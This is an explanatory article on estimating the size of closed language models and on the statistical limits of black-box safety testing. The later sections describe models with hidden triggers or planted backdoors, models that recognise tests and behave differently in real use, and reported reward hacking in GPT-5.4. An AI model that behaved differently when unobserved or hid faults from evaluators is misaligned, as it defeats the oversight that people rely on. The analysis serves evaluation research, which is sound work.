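The best-known method estimates a model's size from how many facts it knows. A skill such as addition takes up little space, because one procedure covers endless problems. But the year a small museum opened can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that knows it must have stored it.

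If the museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, the right year contains log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, of information. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites experiments that put the storage capacity of language models at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. This gives a minimum size:

parameters ≥ (number of independent facts × bits per fact) / (bits per parameter).

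A model that knew a billion such dates would have stored 9 billion bits, so it would need at least 2.25 billion parameters if each parameter stores 4 bits, or 4.5 billion if each stores 2. The formula doesn't give a maximum size, because a huge model trained on very little text would know few facts.

Evaluators can't use the formula directly because they can't ask a model everything it might know. A test of 1,400 questions with 9 bits each covers only 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters, while the largest models have trillions. Evaluators instead have to treat the questions as a sample of the model's knowledge. Larger models should score higher because they can store more, so evaluators fit a curve to the scores of models of known size and use it to estimate the undisclosed size.

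### Li's question set

Bojie Li, of Pine AI, published the first version of the paper in April 2026. The test has seven tiers of 200 questions, ranging from common knowledge to extremely obscure facts. For example, the model must name the capital of Norway in the first tier, say when Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth, and name the body of water that a minor Russian river flows into in the seventh. In many of the harder questions, the model must give a named computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

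Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that all six got wrong. In the first version, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly right answers about scientists. The overall score is the average of the seven tier averages.

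Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.132,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. The line's R², the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, was 0.917. Li also left out each model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The prediction was within a factor of two for 68.5% of the models and within a factor of three for 87.6%.

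Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their scores correlated more closely with their total parameter count (R² of 0.79) than with the number used per token (R² of 0.51), as one would expect if facts are spread across all the experts.

An ordinary benchmark would be a poor measure of size, because developers keep getting more reasoning ability out of the same number of parameters. On GPQA, the science test, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. If factual knowledge had kept pace with general capability per parameter, which by one estimate doubles every 3.5 months, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 1.17 points a month. Across 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, those scores changed by −0.10 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.08. Newer models are apparently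 no better at answering questions about obscure facts than older models of the same size.

### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for *N*:

*N* = 10^((accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147).

A score of 60% gives an exponent of 0.468 / 0.147 = 3.18, and 10^3.18 is about 1,500 billion parameters, or 1.5 trillion. A score of 65% gives an exponent of 3.52 and about 3.3 trillion parameters. If the model correctly answered 70 of the 1,400 questions instead of refusing them, its score would rise by these five points and the estimate would more than double.

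Small errors in score become large errors in estimated size. The open models' scores typically fell about 4.2 points above or below the line, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in size. The 90% prediction interval therefore runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which gives an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters and an interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Many people on social media repeated the 9.7 trillion figure.

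### The re-analysis

Two outside researchers soon reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The paper stated that a tier's score could be negative, but the code raised every negative score to zero. The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these asked about a scientist who shared a name with another researcher.

Raising negative scores to zero changes the slope of the line. Small models gain the most from this floor because they often guess at hard questions and get them wrong. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters scores 0% without the floor and 15% with it, while a model with 1 trillion scores 60% either way. A tenfold increase in size then adds 20 points without the floor and 15 with it. A closed model that scores 70% either way is 10 points above the trillion-parameter model, so its estimated size is 10^(10/20), or 3.2,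 trillion parameters without the floor and 10^(10/15), or 4.6, trillion with it.

The real effect was larger. When the two researchers removed the floor and the flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. R² fell to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened to a factor of 5.7 in each direction, or roughly 260 billion to 8.3 trillion. They warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the right answer and took the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to these choices.

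The corrections also changed comparisons between closed models. In the first version, GPT-5.5 appeared to be 2.4 times as large as GPT-5, which Li read as a sign that OpenAI had scaled up. After the corrections, it appeared to be 1.1 times as large, a difference far too small for the method to detect.

Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody else had reviewed them. Li also calculated the estimates under different combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. Those for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and just removing the floor cut the figure from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion. Li concluded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

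The finding that factual knowledge per parameter hasn't improved over time held up much better, even when the two researchers removed the floor, allowed for differences between developers and left out the models that Li had used to sort the questions. Larger open models still scored higher, though with more scatter around the line.

### The revised version

In the revised version, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers. Without it, no score can be negative, so the floor makes no difference. Li also repaired or replaced many of the faulty questions and refitted the line to 93 open models. The new fit had an R² of 0.910 and a 90% interval of a factor of 3.2 in each direction, and it gave an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

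The paper now shows how the estimates depend on the penalty. Apart from the first row, where the floor has no effect, these figures use floored scores:

| Score for a wrong answer | R² on open models | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| −0.25 | 0.936 | 1.6 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| −0.5 | 0.935 | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| −1 | 0.934 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
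| −2 | 0.920 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

In the first row of the table, GPT-4.1's estimated size is four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, but in the last row it is smaller. When GPT-4.1 doesn't know an obscure fact, it nearly always guesses, while Claude models usually decline to answer, so a heavier penalty for wrong answers raises Claude's estimated size relative to GPT-4.1's. Li chose no penalty, even though it gives the lowest R² in the table, because it leaves no setting that somebody could adjust to get a preferred answer. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't make the estimates in the first row more likely to be correct.

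Refusals distort the size estimates under any of these rules. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15% and scored 21.5 points higher overall. On the revised line, that score gap corresponds to a factor of about 22 in estimated size. This is an elicitation gap, because a model that has learned a fact but refuses to state it looks the same as one that never learned it. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

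A model's score can also change with its settings. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 70.7% with reasoning on and 56.1% with it off. The revised line, accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.242, converts these scores to estimates of about 840 billion and 100 billion parameters. Turning on reasoning doesn't add parameters, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

### Predicting the next word of famous books

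*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models have memorized texts that nearly all of them were trained on, rather than obscure facts. The evaluator gives a model a few consecutive words from a text such as *Alice in Wonderland* and asks for the next word. Larger models predict more of these words correctly.

Estimating size this way relies on two assumptions. The first is that very popular texts make up about the same share of every model's training data. The second is that a model's size has more effect on how well it remembers these texts than any other factor, including the length of training and later fine-tuning.

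Nikolić used 37 popular texts, including the Bible, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, with fragments of six lengths from 4 to 24 words. Each model's results, both as they stood and after subtracting its accuracy on four obscure texts, form a list of 444 numbers. The first principal component reduces the list to a single index *z*, and a curve fitted to 19 dense open models (which use all their parameters for every token) converts the index to a size:

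parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*).

An index of 0 corresponds to 41 billion parameters and an index of 2 to about 142 billion. The fit had an R² of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the omitted model's actual size.

A second method compares two models directly. For each text, the evaluator averages the difference in accuracy between the models, then checks how often randomly flipping the signs of these averages would give the leading model an equally large overall lead. If one model did better on all of ten texts, only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs would give it as large a lead. When the test indicated that one open model was larger than another, it was correct about 90% of the time.

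To check the first assumption, Nikolić ranked the popular texts by how well each model predicted them. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.906 between models, compared with 0.428 for the obscure texts. This fits the assumption but doesn't establish it, because models might agree simply because some texts are easier for any model to predict. Also, a ranking of only four obscure texts can vary a lot by chance.

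Mixtures of experts don't fit the curve, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound for them. The bound is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the mixture clearly beats, whichever is higher. Nikolić reports that the bound held for all 16 open mixtures tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the model's stated size.

Closed models may be mixtures too, so they also get lower bounds:

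| Closed model | Lower bound, billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 111 each |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 |

The matching figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 don't establish a strict limit on the size of OpenAI's models, although Nikolić suggests they indicate one. The bound of 111 billion parameters is the size of Command A, one of the dense models used for comparison, so the three OpenAI models need only have beaten Command A and failed to clearly beat the next one up. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models have the same bound, and their stated sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

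Nikolić's lower bounds are compatible with most of Li's estimates because they are much lower. But the two methods give conflicting results on whether Anthropic's Haiku models grew. In Li's first version, the estimate fell from 158 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 65 billion for Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić's bound rose from 35 to 49 billion. Li and Nikolić both attribute the drop in Li's estimate to the newer model's stricter refusals. Nikolić's test, completing a line of *Alice in Wonderland*, probably triggers fewer refusals, though a model trained not to recite books would look smaller on it.

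### Width from output probabilities

Another approach uses the network's structure and needs no assumptions about what the model has learned. Before a transformer picks a token, it computes a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is its width. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but all their scores depend on only *d* numbers.

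Suppose a model has a width of 2, so it computes its scores from two internal numbers, and its vocabulary has three tokens. The first token's score is the first number, the second token's score is the second number, and the third token's score is their sum. Three prompts might produce the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). Plotted in three dimensions, these points and those from any other prompt lie on a plane through the origin. An outsider who sees only the scores can therefore work out that two numbers produce them.

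To find the width *d* of a real model, the evaluator collects more score lists than the model could plausibly have dimensions and calculates their rank, which is the number of independent directions among them. The rank stops rising at *d*. Rounding adds variation in other directions, but it is usually much smaller, so the evaluator looks for where the variation drops sharply. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders could recover the width of commercial models this way if the provider revealed enough about the token probabilities.

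The bridging assumption here is only that the final step is an ordinary matrix multiplication and that the provider doesn't alter the results. Nobody has to calibrate the method on other models. But width is only one part of size. A common rule of thumb for dense transformers is

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width².

A dense model with a width of 8,192 would have about 64 billion parameters with 80 layers and about 97 billion with 120. A mixture of experts with the same width could be many times larger, because adding experts adds parameters without making the model wider.

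### Response times and prices

Most providers no longer show customers enough probabilities for the original method to work. They typically reveal only the probability of each token the model writes. NightVision, a method published in July 2026, works around this limit by using many prompts that reveal probabilities for the same set of tokens. This again gives the evaluator comparable lists from which to estimate the model's width.

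NightVision then measures how long the model takes to produce its first token. A deeper model should take longer because it needs more steps to process a prompt, so NightVision estimates the depth and parameter count from the delay and the width. On 32 open models, the average error in width was 23%, and 9% for mixtures of experts. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count were within 53%.

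These errors compound because the parameter count depends on the square of the width. Even if the depth were right, overestimating the width by 23% would inflate the size by 51% (1.23² = 1.51). Timing also reintroduces an assumption about things outside the model, since a slow response could come from a deep network, old hardware or a queue of other customers, and the provider controls all three.

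Outsiders also estimate size from a model's speed and price. To write a token, the hardware has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. If the hardware can read 8 trillion bytes a second and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the hardware can read at most 80 billion bytes per token. The model can then have at most 80 billion active parameters if each takes up one byte, or 160 billion if the provider has compressed them to half a byte each. The calculation fails if the system drafts several tokens at once, and estimates from price also depend on the provider's profit margin, which is unknown. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates from serving costs at more than a factor of two.

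Speed-based estimates could complement the memory tests, but the two are hard to combine. Speed gives an upper limit on the number of parameters a model uses at once, while the memory tests give a lower limit on its total number of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total can be ten or more times the number used at once.

### A good fit does not guarantee a good extrapolation

An R² above 0.9 shows that the line closely fits the models used to draw it, but not that its estimates for other models are accurate. In Li's revised version, a penalty of −0.5 gives an R² of 0.935 with the floor and 0.905 without it. Both would normally count as excellent fits, yet the first puts GPT-5.5 at 4.6 trillion parameters and the second at 2.2 trillion. Too few open models are anywhere near that size to determine which estimate is closer.

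R² is also higher when the models vary greatly in size. The largest model in Li's data has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a fitted line can account for most of the variation and still be wrong by a factor of two or three for a particular model. An error of that size would still let us distinguish a 7-billion-parameter model from a 700-billion-parameter one, but not determine whether OpenAI had doubled the size of its flagship.

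The largest models can also gain points on questions that were of little use in calibrating the size estimate. In the first version, with its floored scores, the sixth tier was almost useless for distinguishing open models, since even the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored only 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 43.2% on that tier with reasoning turned on, which added 6.2 points to its average (43.2 / 7) and multiplied its estimated size by about 2.6. Knowing so many more obscure facts is some evidence that GPT-5.5 is large, but the open models' scores on this tier were too low to establish how much those 6.2 points should increase the estimate.

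Leaving out one model at a time doesn't test this kind of prediction well, because the remaining models usually include others of similar size. A harder and more informative test would be to fit the line to models below 100 billion parameters and predict all the larger ones, much as Ruan and colleagues did with benchmark scores.

Nikolić's results show how much accuracy a method can lose on a new kind of model. The curve predicted the size of each of the 19 dense models to within a factor of two when that model was left out of the fit. It came that close for only seven of the 16 open mixtures of experts, and it put a model with a trillion parameters at 198 billion. Nikolić could see these errors because the sizes were public, and because of them gave only lower bounds for closed models.

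Closed models may differ from the calibration set in size, design, training data and how often they decline to answer, all at once. Adding more small open models to the set would do little to fix this. It would help to have open models with several trillion parameters, or for a developer to disclose the size of even one large closed model, because researchers could then check an estimate at the sizes where they most want to use the method.

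## What testing from outside cannot establish

A developer can check an estimate of a model's size against the true figure, but nobody has a true figure for a behaviour that a model has never shown. Evaluators often have to work from a count of zero observed cases.

If a behaviour has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

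(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without misbehaving, the 95% upper bound on its misbehavior rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 trials about 5% of the time. If it answered 10 million requests a day, it would misbehave about 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without misbehavior.

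The bound also depends on the trials being independent and the grader catching every case. If the 3,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10%. A grader that misses half of all cases doubles the bound to 6/*n*.

### A condition that tests rarely meet

The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of that use. Suppose a model misbehaves only under a condition that occurs in each test with probability ε. The chance that the condition occurs at least once in *m* tests is at most *m*ε, the sum of the separate chances. If the condition occurs in one test in a million, the chance that it occurs at all in 10,000 tests is at most 1%.

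At least 99% of the time, then, the model passes every test, and the evaluator reports an upper bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct for inputs like those tested. But if the condition holds in 20% of real use, the model's rate of misbehavior is more than 600 times the bound. The clean result is hardly any evidence that the fault is absent, because a faulty model produces it at least 99% of the time and a sound one 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio is almost 1, as it is for a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one.

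A condition can be rare in testing but common in use without anyone having planned it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers tested it almost entirely on clear roads, but whose owner drives it in snow on nearly every trip.

### Two models that the tests can't separate

Srivastava turns this observation into lower bounds on an evaluator's error. A "trigger" is any input on which the hidden condition holds.

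| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of tests | 10,000 |
| ε | Highest probability that a test contains a trigger | One in a million |
| δ | Lowest probability that a real use contains a trigger | 20% |
| ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | Average harm without and with a trigger, from 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 |
| *L* | Difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | 1 |

The evaluator wants to know the average harm in real use. The argument compares a safe model, which has no trigger, with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on triggers. In the example, the safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 20%.

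1. A single test can tell the models apart with probability at most ε.
2. All *m* tests therefore come out the same for both models with probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*, which is 99% here.
3. When the results are the same, the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both models, and no estimate is close to both 0 and 20%.

It follows that, however the evaluator calculates the estimate, the expected error for at least one of the two models is

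error ≥ (δ*L* / 4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

This comes to about 5 percentage points in the example. When *m*ε is at most 1/6, the error is at least 5δ*L*/24. The proof is cautious by about a factor of two, because an evaluator who sees identical results can do no better than report 10%, which is wrong by 10 points either way. More tests eventually lower the bound, to about a quarter of a point with 3 million.

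These bounds are for an evaluator who draws tests from a fixed pool. An adaptive evaluator chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers and might be expected to do better. To rule this out, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every possible input has probability ε of being one and the pattern has no meaning to discover. An ordinary answer then gives no hint about where to look next, and the chance of finding a trigger in *m* tests is still at most *m*ε. The bound becomes

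error ≥ (ε*L* / 4)(1 − *m*ε).

The adaptive bound has ε where the first bound had δ, which makes it far weaker. In the example, it guarantees an error of only about one in four million. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests, so an evaluator who reported zero risk would be almost exactly right. Srivastava acknowledges this difference between the bounds. The adaptive result therefore doesn't show that a resourceful tester, who could think to try a car in snow, would miss a fault that appears in 20% of uses.

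Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but impossible for an adaptive tester to find. An input is a trigger only if two parts of it match under a secret function. Whoever runs the deployment can add the matching part to every request, making every request a trigger (δ = 100%), yet an evaluator with a realistic amount of computing time does no better than guessing. The result fails if the evaluator can compute the secret function. It describes a planted backdoor with an accomplice in the deployment, which is a different problem from a model that happens to notice when it is being tested.

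### What internal access buys

Srivastava's last theorem gives the evaluator a probe that reads the model's internal activity and flags triggers. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. If both shares are 90%, γ is 0.8. To estimate the risk to within *r* with a failure probability of at most η, the theorem asks for

samples ≥ (18 / (γ²*r*²)) × ln(12/η).

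Keeping the error within 5 points with a 5% probability of failure takes about 62,000 samples. Internal access seems to remove the obstacle, because it no longer matters how rarely triggers appear in the tests.

But in the theorem, this evaluator also has samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator didn't have. With those samples, reading the outputs would be enough. If 20% of uses contain a trigger, 15 random uses have a 96% chance of including at least one. Averaging the harm in about 740 uses would estimate the risk with the same guarantee. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the samples, not the probe. Internal access can help in other ways. For example, noise injection sometimes brings out a hidden ability without anyone finding the trigger.

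### How far to trust the proofs

The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its results are better supported than others. The bound for fixed tests uses a standard statistical argument, and each step holds.

The cryptographic proof has a gap because it assumes that a function that is hard to reverse will also keep a tester from finding any matching pair. Such a function can still have a matching pair that is publicly known. RSA, a widely used cipher, turns 1 into 1 whatever the key, so a tester could try that pair. A function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key would probably close the gap. Srivastava notes that Goldwasser and colleagues used such functions in 2022 to plant backdoors in machine learning models.

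The theorem about probes is wrong as stated because its proof drops a factor when correcting for the probe's mistakes. If the probe is 90% accurate, triggers appear in 20% of uses, and harm occurs only on triggers, the formula's risk estimate converges to 11% instead of 20% as the evaluator collects more samples. The proof also contains leftover draft text, including an abandoned attempt to justify a smaller number of samples. These problems don't affect the bound for fixed tests, which is the most useful result in the paper.

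That bound depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires the two models to agree perfectly when there is no trigger, and real models probably come close to this without reaching it. The locked models that Tan and colleagues built also responded to wrong passwords in the right format, so their triggers were much more common than intended. Srivastava says that the bounds describe the worst case and don't imply that typical models have such triggers.

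This limit also applies only when the evaluator cannot observe the model in real use. That is often the case before release but rarely afterwards, when a fault in 20% of uses would show up almost at once. Waiting until release to find the fault is reasonable if it is a rude reply, but not if one failure could be catastrophic.

### When the model can recognise a test

If a model can recognise tests, then "this is not a test" can itself be the trigger. It is absent from every test and present in nearly all real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes an argument about this case with three premises:

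1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on signals that are correlated with testing.
3. Two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

The conclusion that no test result can favour one hypothesis over the other is true, but it is almost a restatement of the third premise. The proof hardly needs the second premise, because the same problem arises with calculators, which don't recognise tests. No finite list of multiplications can distinguish a sound calculator from one that fails only on a product nobody has tried. People trust calculators anyway, because they assume that a machine that gets thousands of varied products right is using a general method.

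Test results can therefore support conclusions about untested situations only with an added assumption about how behaviour carries over to them. Santos-Grueiro states that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and that it applies where nothing else constrains behaviour outside the tests. A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the usual assumption that untested situations resemble tested ones, and running more tests of the same kind can't repair this.

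In one simulation of this problem, agents had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and in the tests the safe bridge always had visible guardrails. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another took risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a second setting, where the guardrails were missing half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

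The 100,000 tests did not help tell these agents apart, but an evaluator who suspected that guardrails mattered could have done so with a few runs without them. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to choose between two harmless labels according to whether the prompt announced a test. The model chose perfectly on new questions but mostly failed when the announcement was reworded. An evaluator may therefore be able to detect behaviour that depends on a cue by varying the cue, at least in a model trained this simply.

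A more useful part of the paper limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let *Z* be everything the model can observe and *R* be the setting it is in, either test or use. Their mutual information, *I*(*Z*; *R*), measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. If the two settings are equally common, then for any behaviour,

difference in its rate between tests and use ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*)).

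Suppose the input contains a yes-or-no signal that correctly identifies the setting 55% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), so the rate of any behaviour can differ between settings by at most 10 percentage points. If the signal is right 80% of the time, the limit rises to 62 points, which is too loose to be much use.

Making tests more like real use limits what a model could hide, whatever its motives, because it leaves the model less information for telling the two apart. That information is hard to measure. A classifier can prove that test inputs differ from real ones by separating them, but its failure to do so doesn't prove that they are the same, since the model might detect a difference the classifier missed.

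### Drawing tests from real use

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations with an earlier model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

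Tests built from older conversations address both arguments. A condition that is common in use will also be common in these tests, unless it appeared only after those conversations took place, and the prompts contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues report that evaluation awareness was about as common in the simulated conversations as in real traffic, and far less common than in traditional tests.

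They compared forecasts with real rates in 60 cases, covering three releases in the GPT-5 series. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, mainly because many rates barely changed.

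The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulated environment, probably including its imitation of the tools the model uses, rather than from the older conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

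Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still informative forecasts. With either source, to show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.003% of replies, an evaluator still needs about 100,000 replies in which it never appears.

### Forecasting what the tests didn't show

Even when 1,000 trials produce zero cases of a behavior, they contain more information than that count. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that the model complies with each query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to a given answer. They then use the queries with the highest chances to forecast what a much larger number of queries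 would produce.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the value such that only one query in *n* has a chance above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions −ln *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest chances in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, −ln *Q* is 16 at the top 1% and 8 at the top 0.1%. It halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so the forecast continues the halving:

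| Queries | −ln *Q* | Highest chance expected for any query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong. The forecast is that one query among 100,000 will work about one time in seven.

Rare failures also add up over many queries, just as repeated attempts at one problem do, even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

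To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked them against up to 90,000 others. Forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it makes the model look safer than it is.

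A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast the developer would have only the count of zero. However, with only ten values, luck in the choice of test queries can change the line's slope. The largest checks covered about a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model may answer billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers learn from each attempt. If a provider hides token probabilities, outsiders must also sample each query many times.

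### RareTrap

RareTrap, a method published in September 2026, steers tests towards the rare behaviour and records how much steering that took, rather than extrapolating beyond the data. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. The method needs only black-box access.

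The method first needs a precise definition of a random prompt. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens, using the way a small "surrogate" language model represents its vocabulary. Every possible prompt then has a definite probability. For answers of at least 20,000 tokens, the search runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record how long the model's answers are.
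2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach 20,000 tokens, then multiply the shares.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of prompts reached the target, so the estimate is

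0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000.

This took 3,700 prompts. Drawing that many at random would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues checked four estimates for open-weight models against plain random sampling. They ran RareTrap five times for each, and the average always fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered. The estimates for commercial models are also less certain because the calculation treats a model's answer to a given prompt as fixed. That was true of the open models in the study, but the commercial ones answered with their normal random sampling.

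The estimates also depend heavily on which surrogate generates the prompts. These are the probabilities of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

| Model tested | Prompts generated with the model itself | Prompts generated with Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's figure changes by a factor of almost 60, and Mistral's moves in the opposite direction. A rate exists only for a given distribution of prompts, so neither column is the model's "true" rate. Using one surrogate for every model allows a fair comparison on those prompts. But people don't type strings of random tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Estimating that would require a similar search over realistic conversations.

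Both methods can get below the 3/*n* limit because they assume that a rare behaviour has milder or less likely versions which tests can find. Long answers fit this assumption well, since a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is often close to one that produces 20,000. Srivastava's unsafe model has no such versions. Without the trigger, it gives exactly the same answers as the safe model, with the same probabilities. Jones and colleagues' line would therefore be the same for both models, and RareTrap would find no milder behaviour to guide its search.
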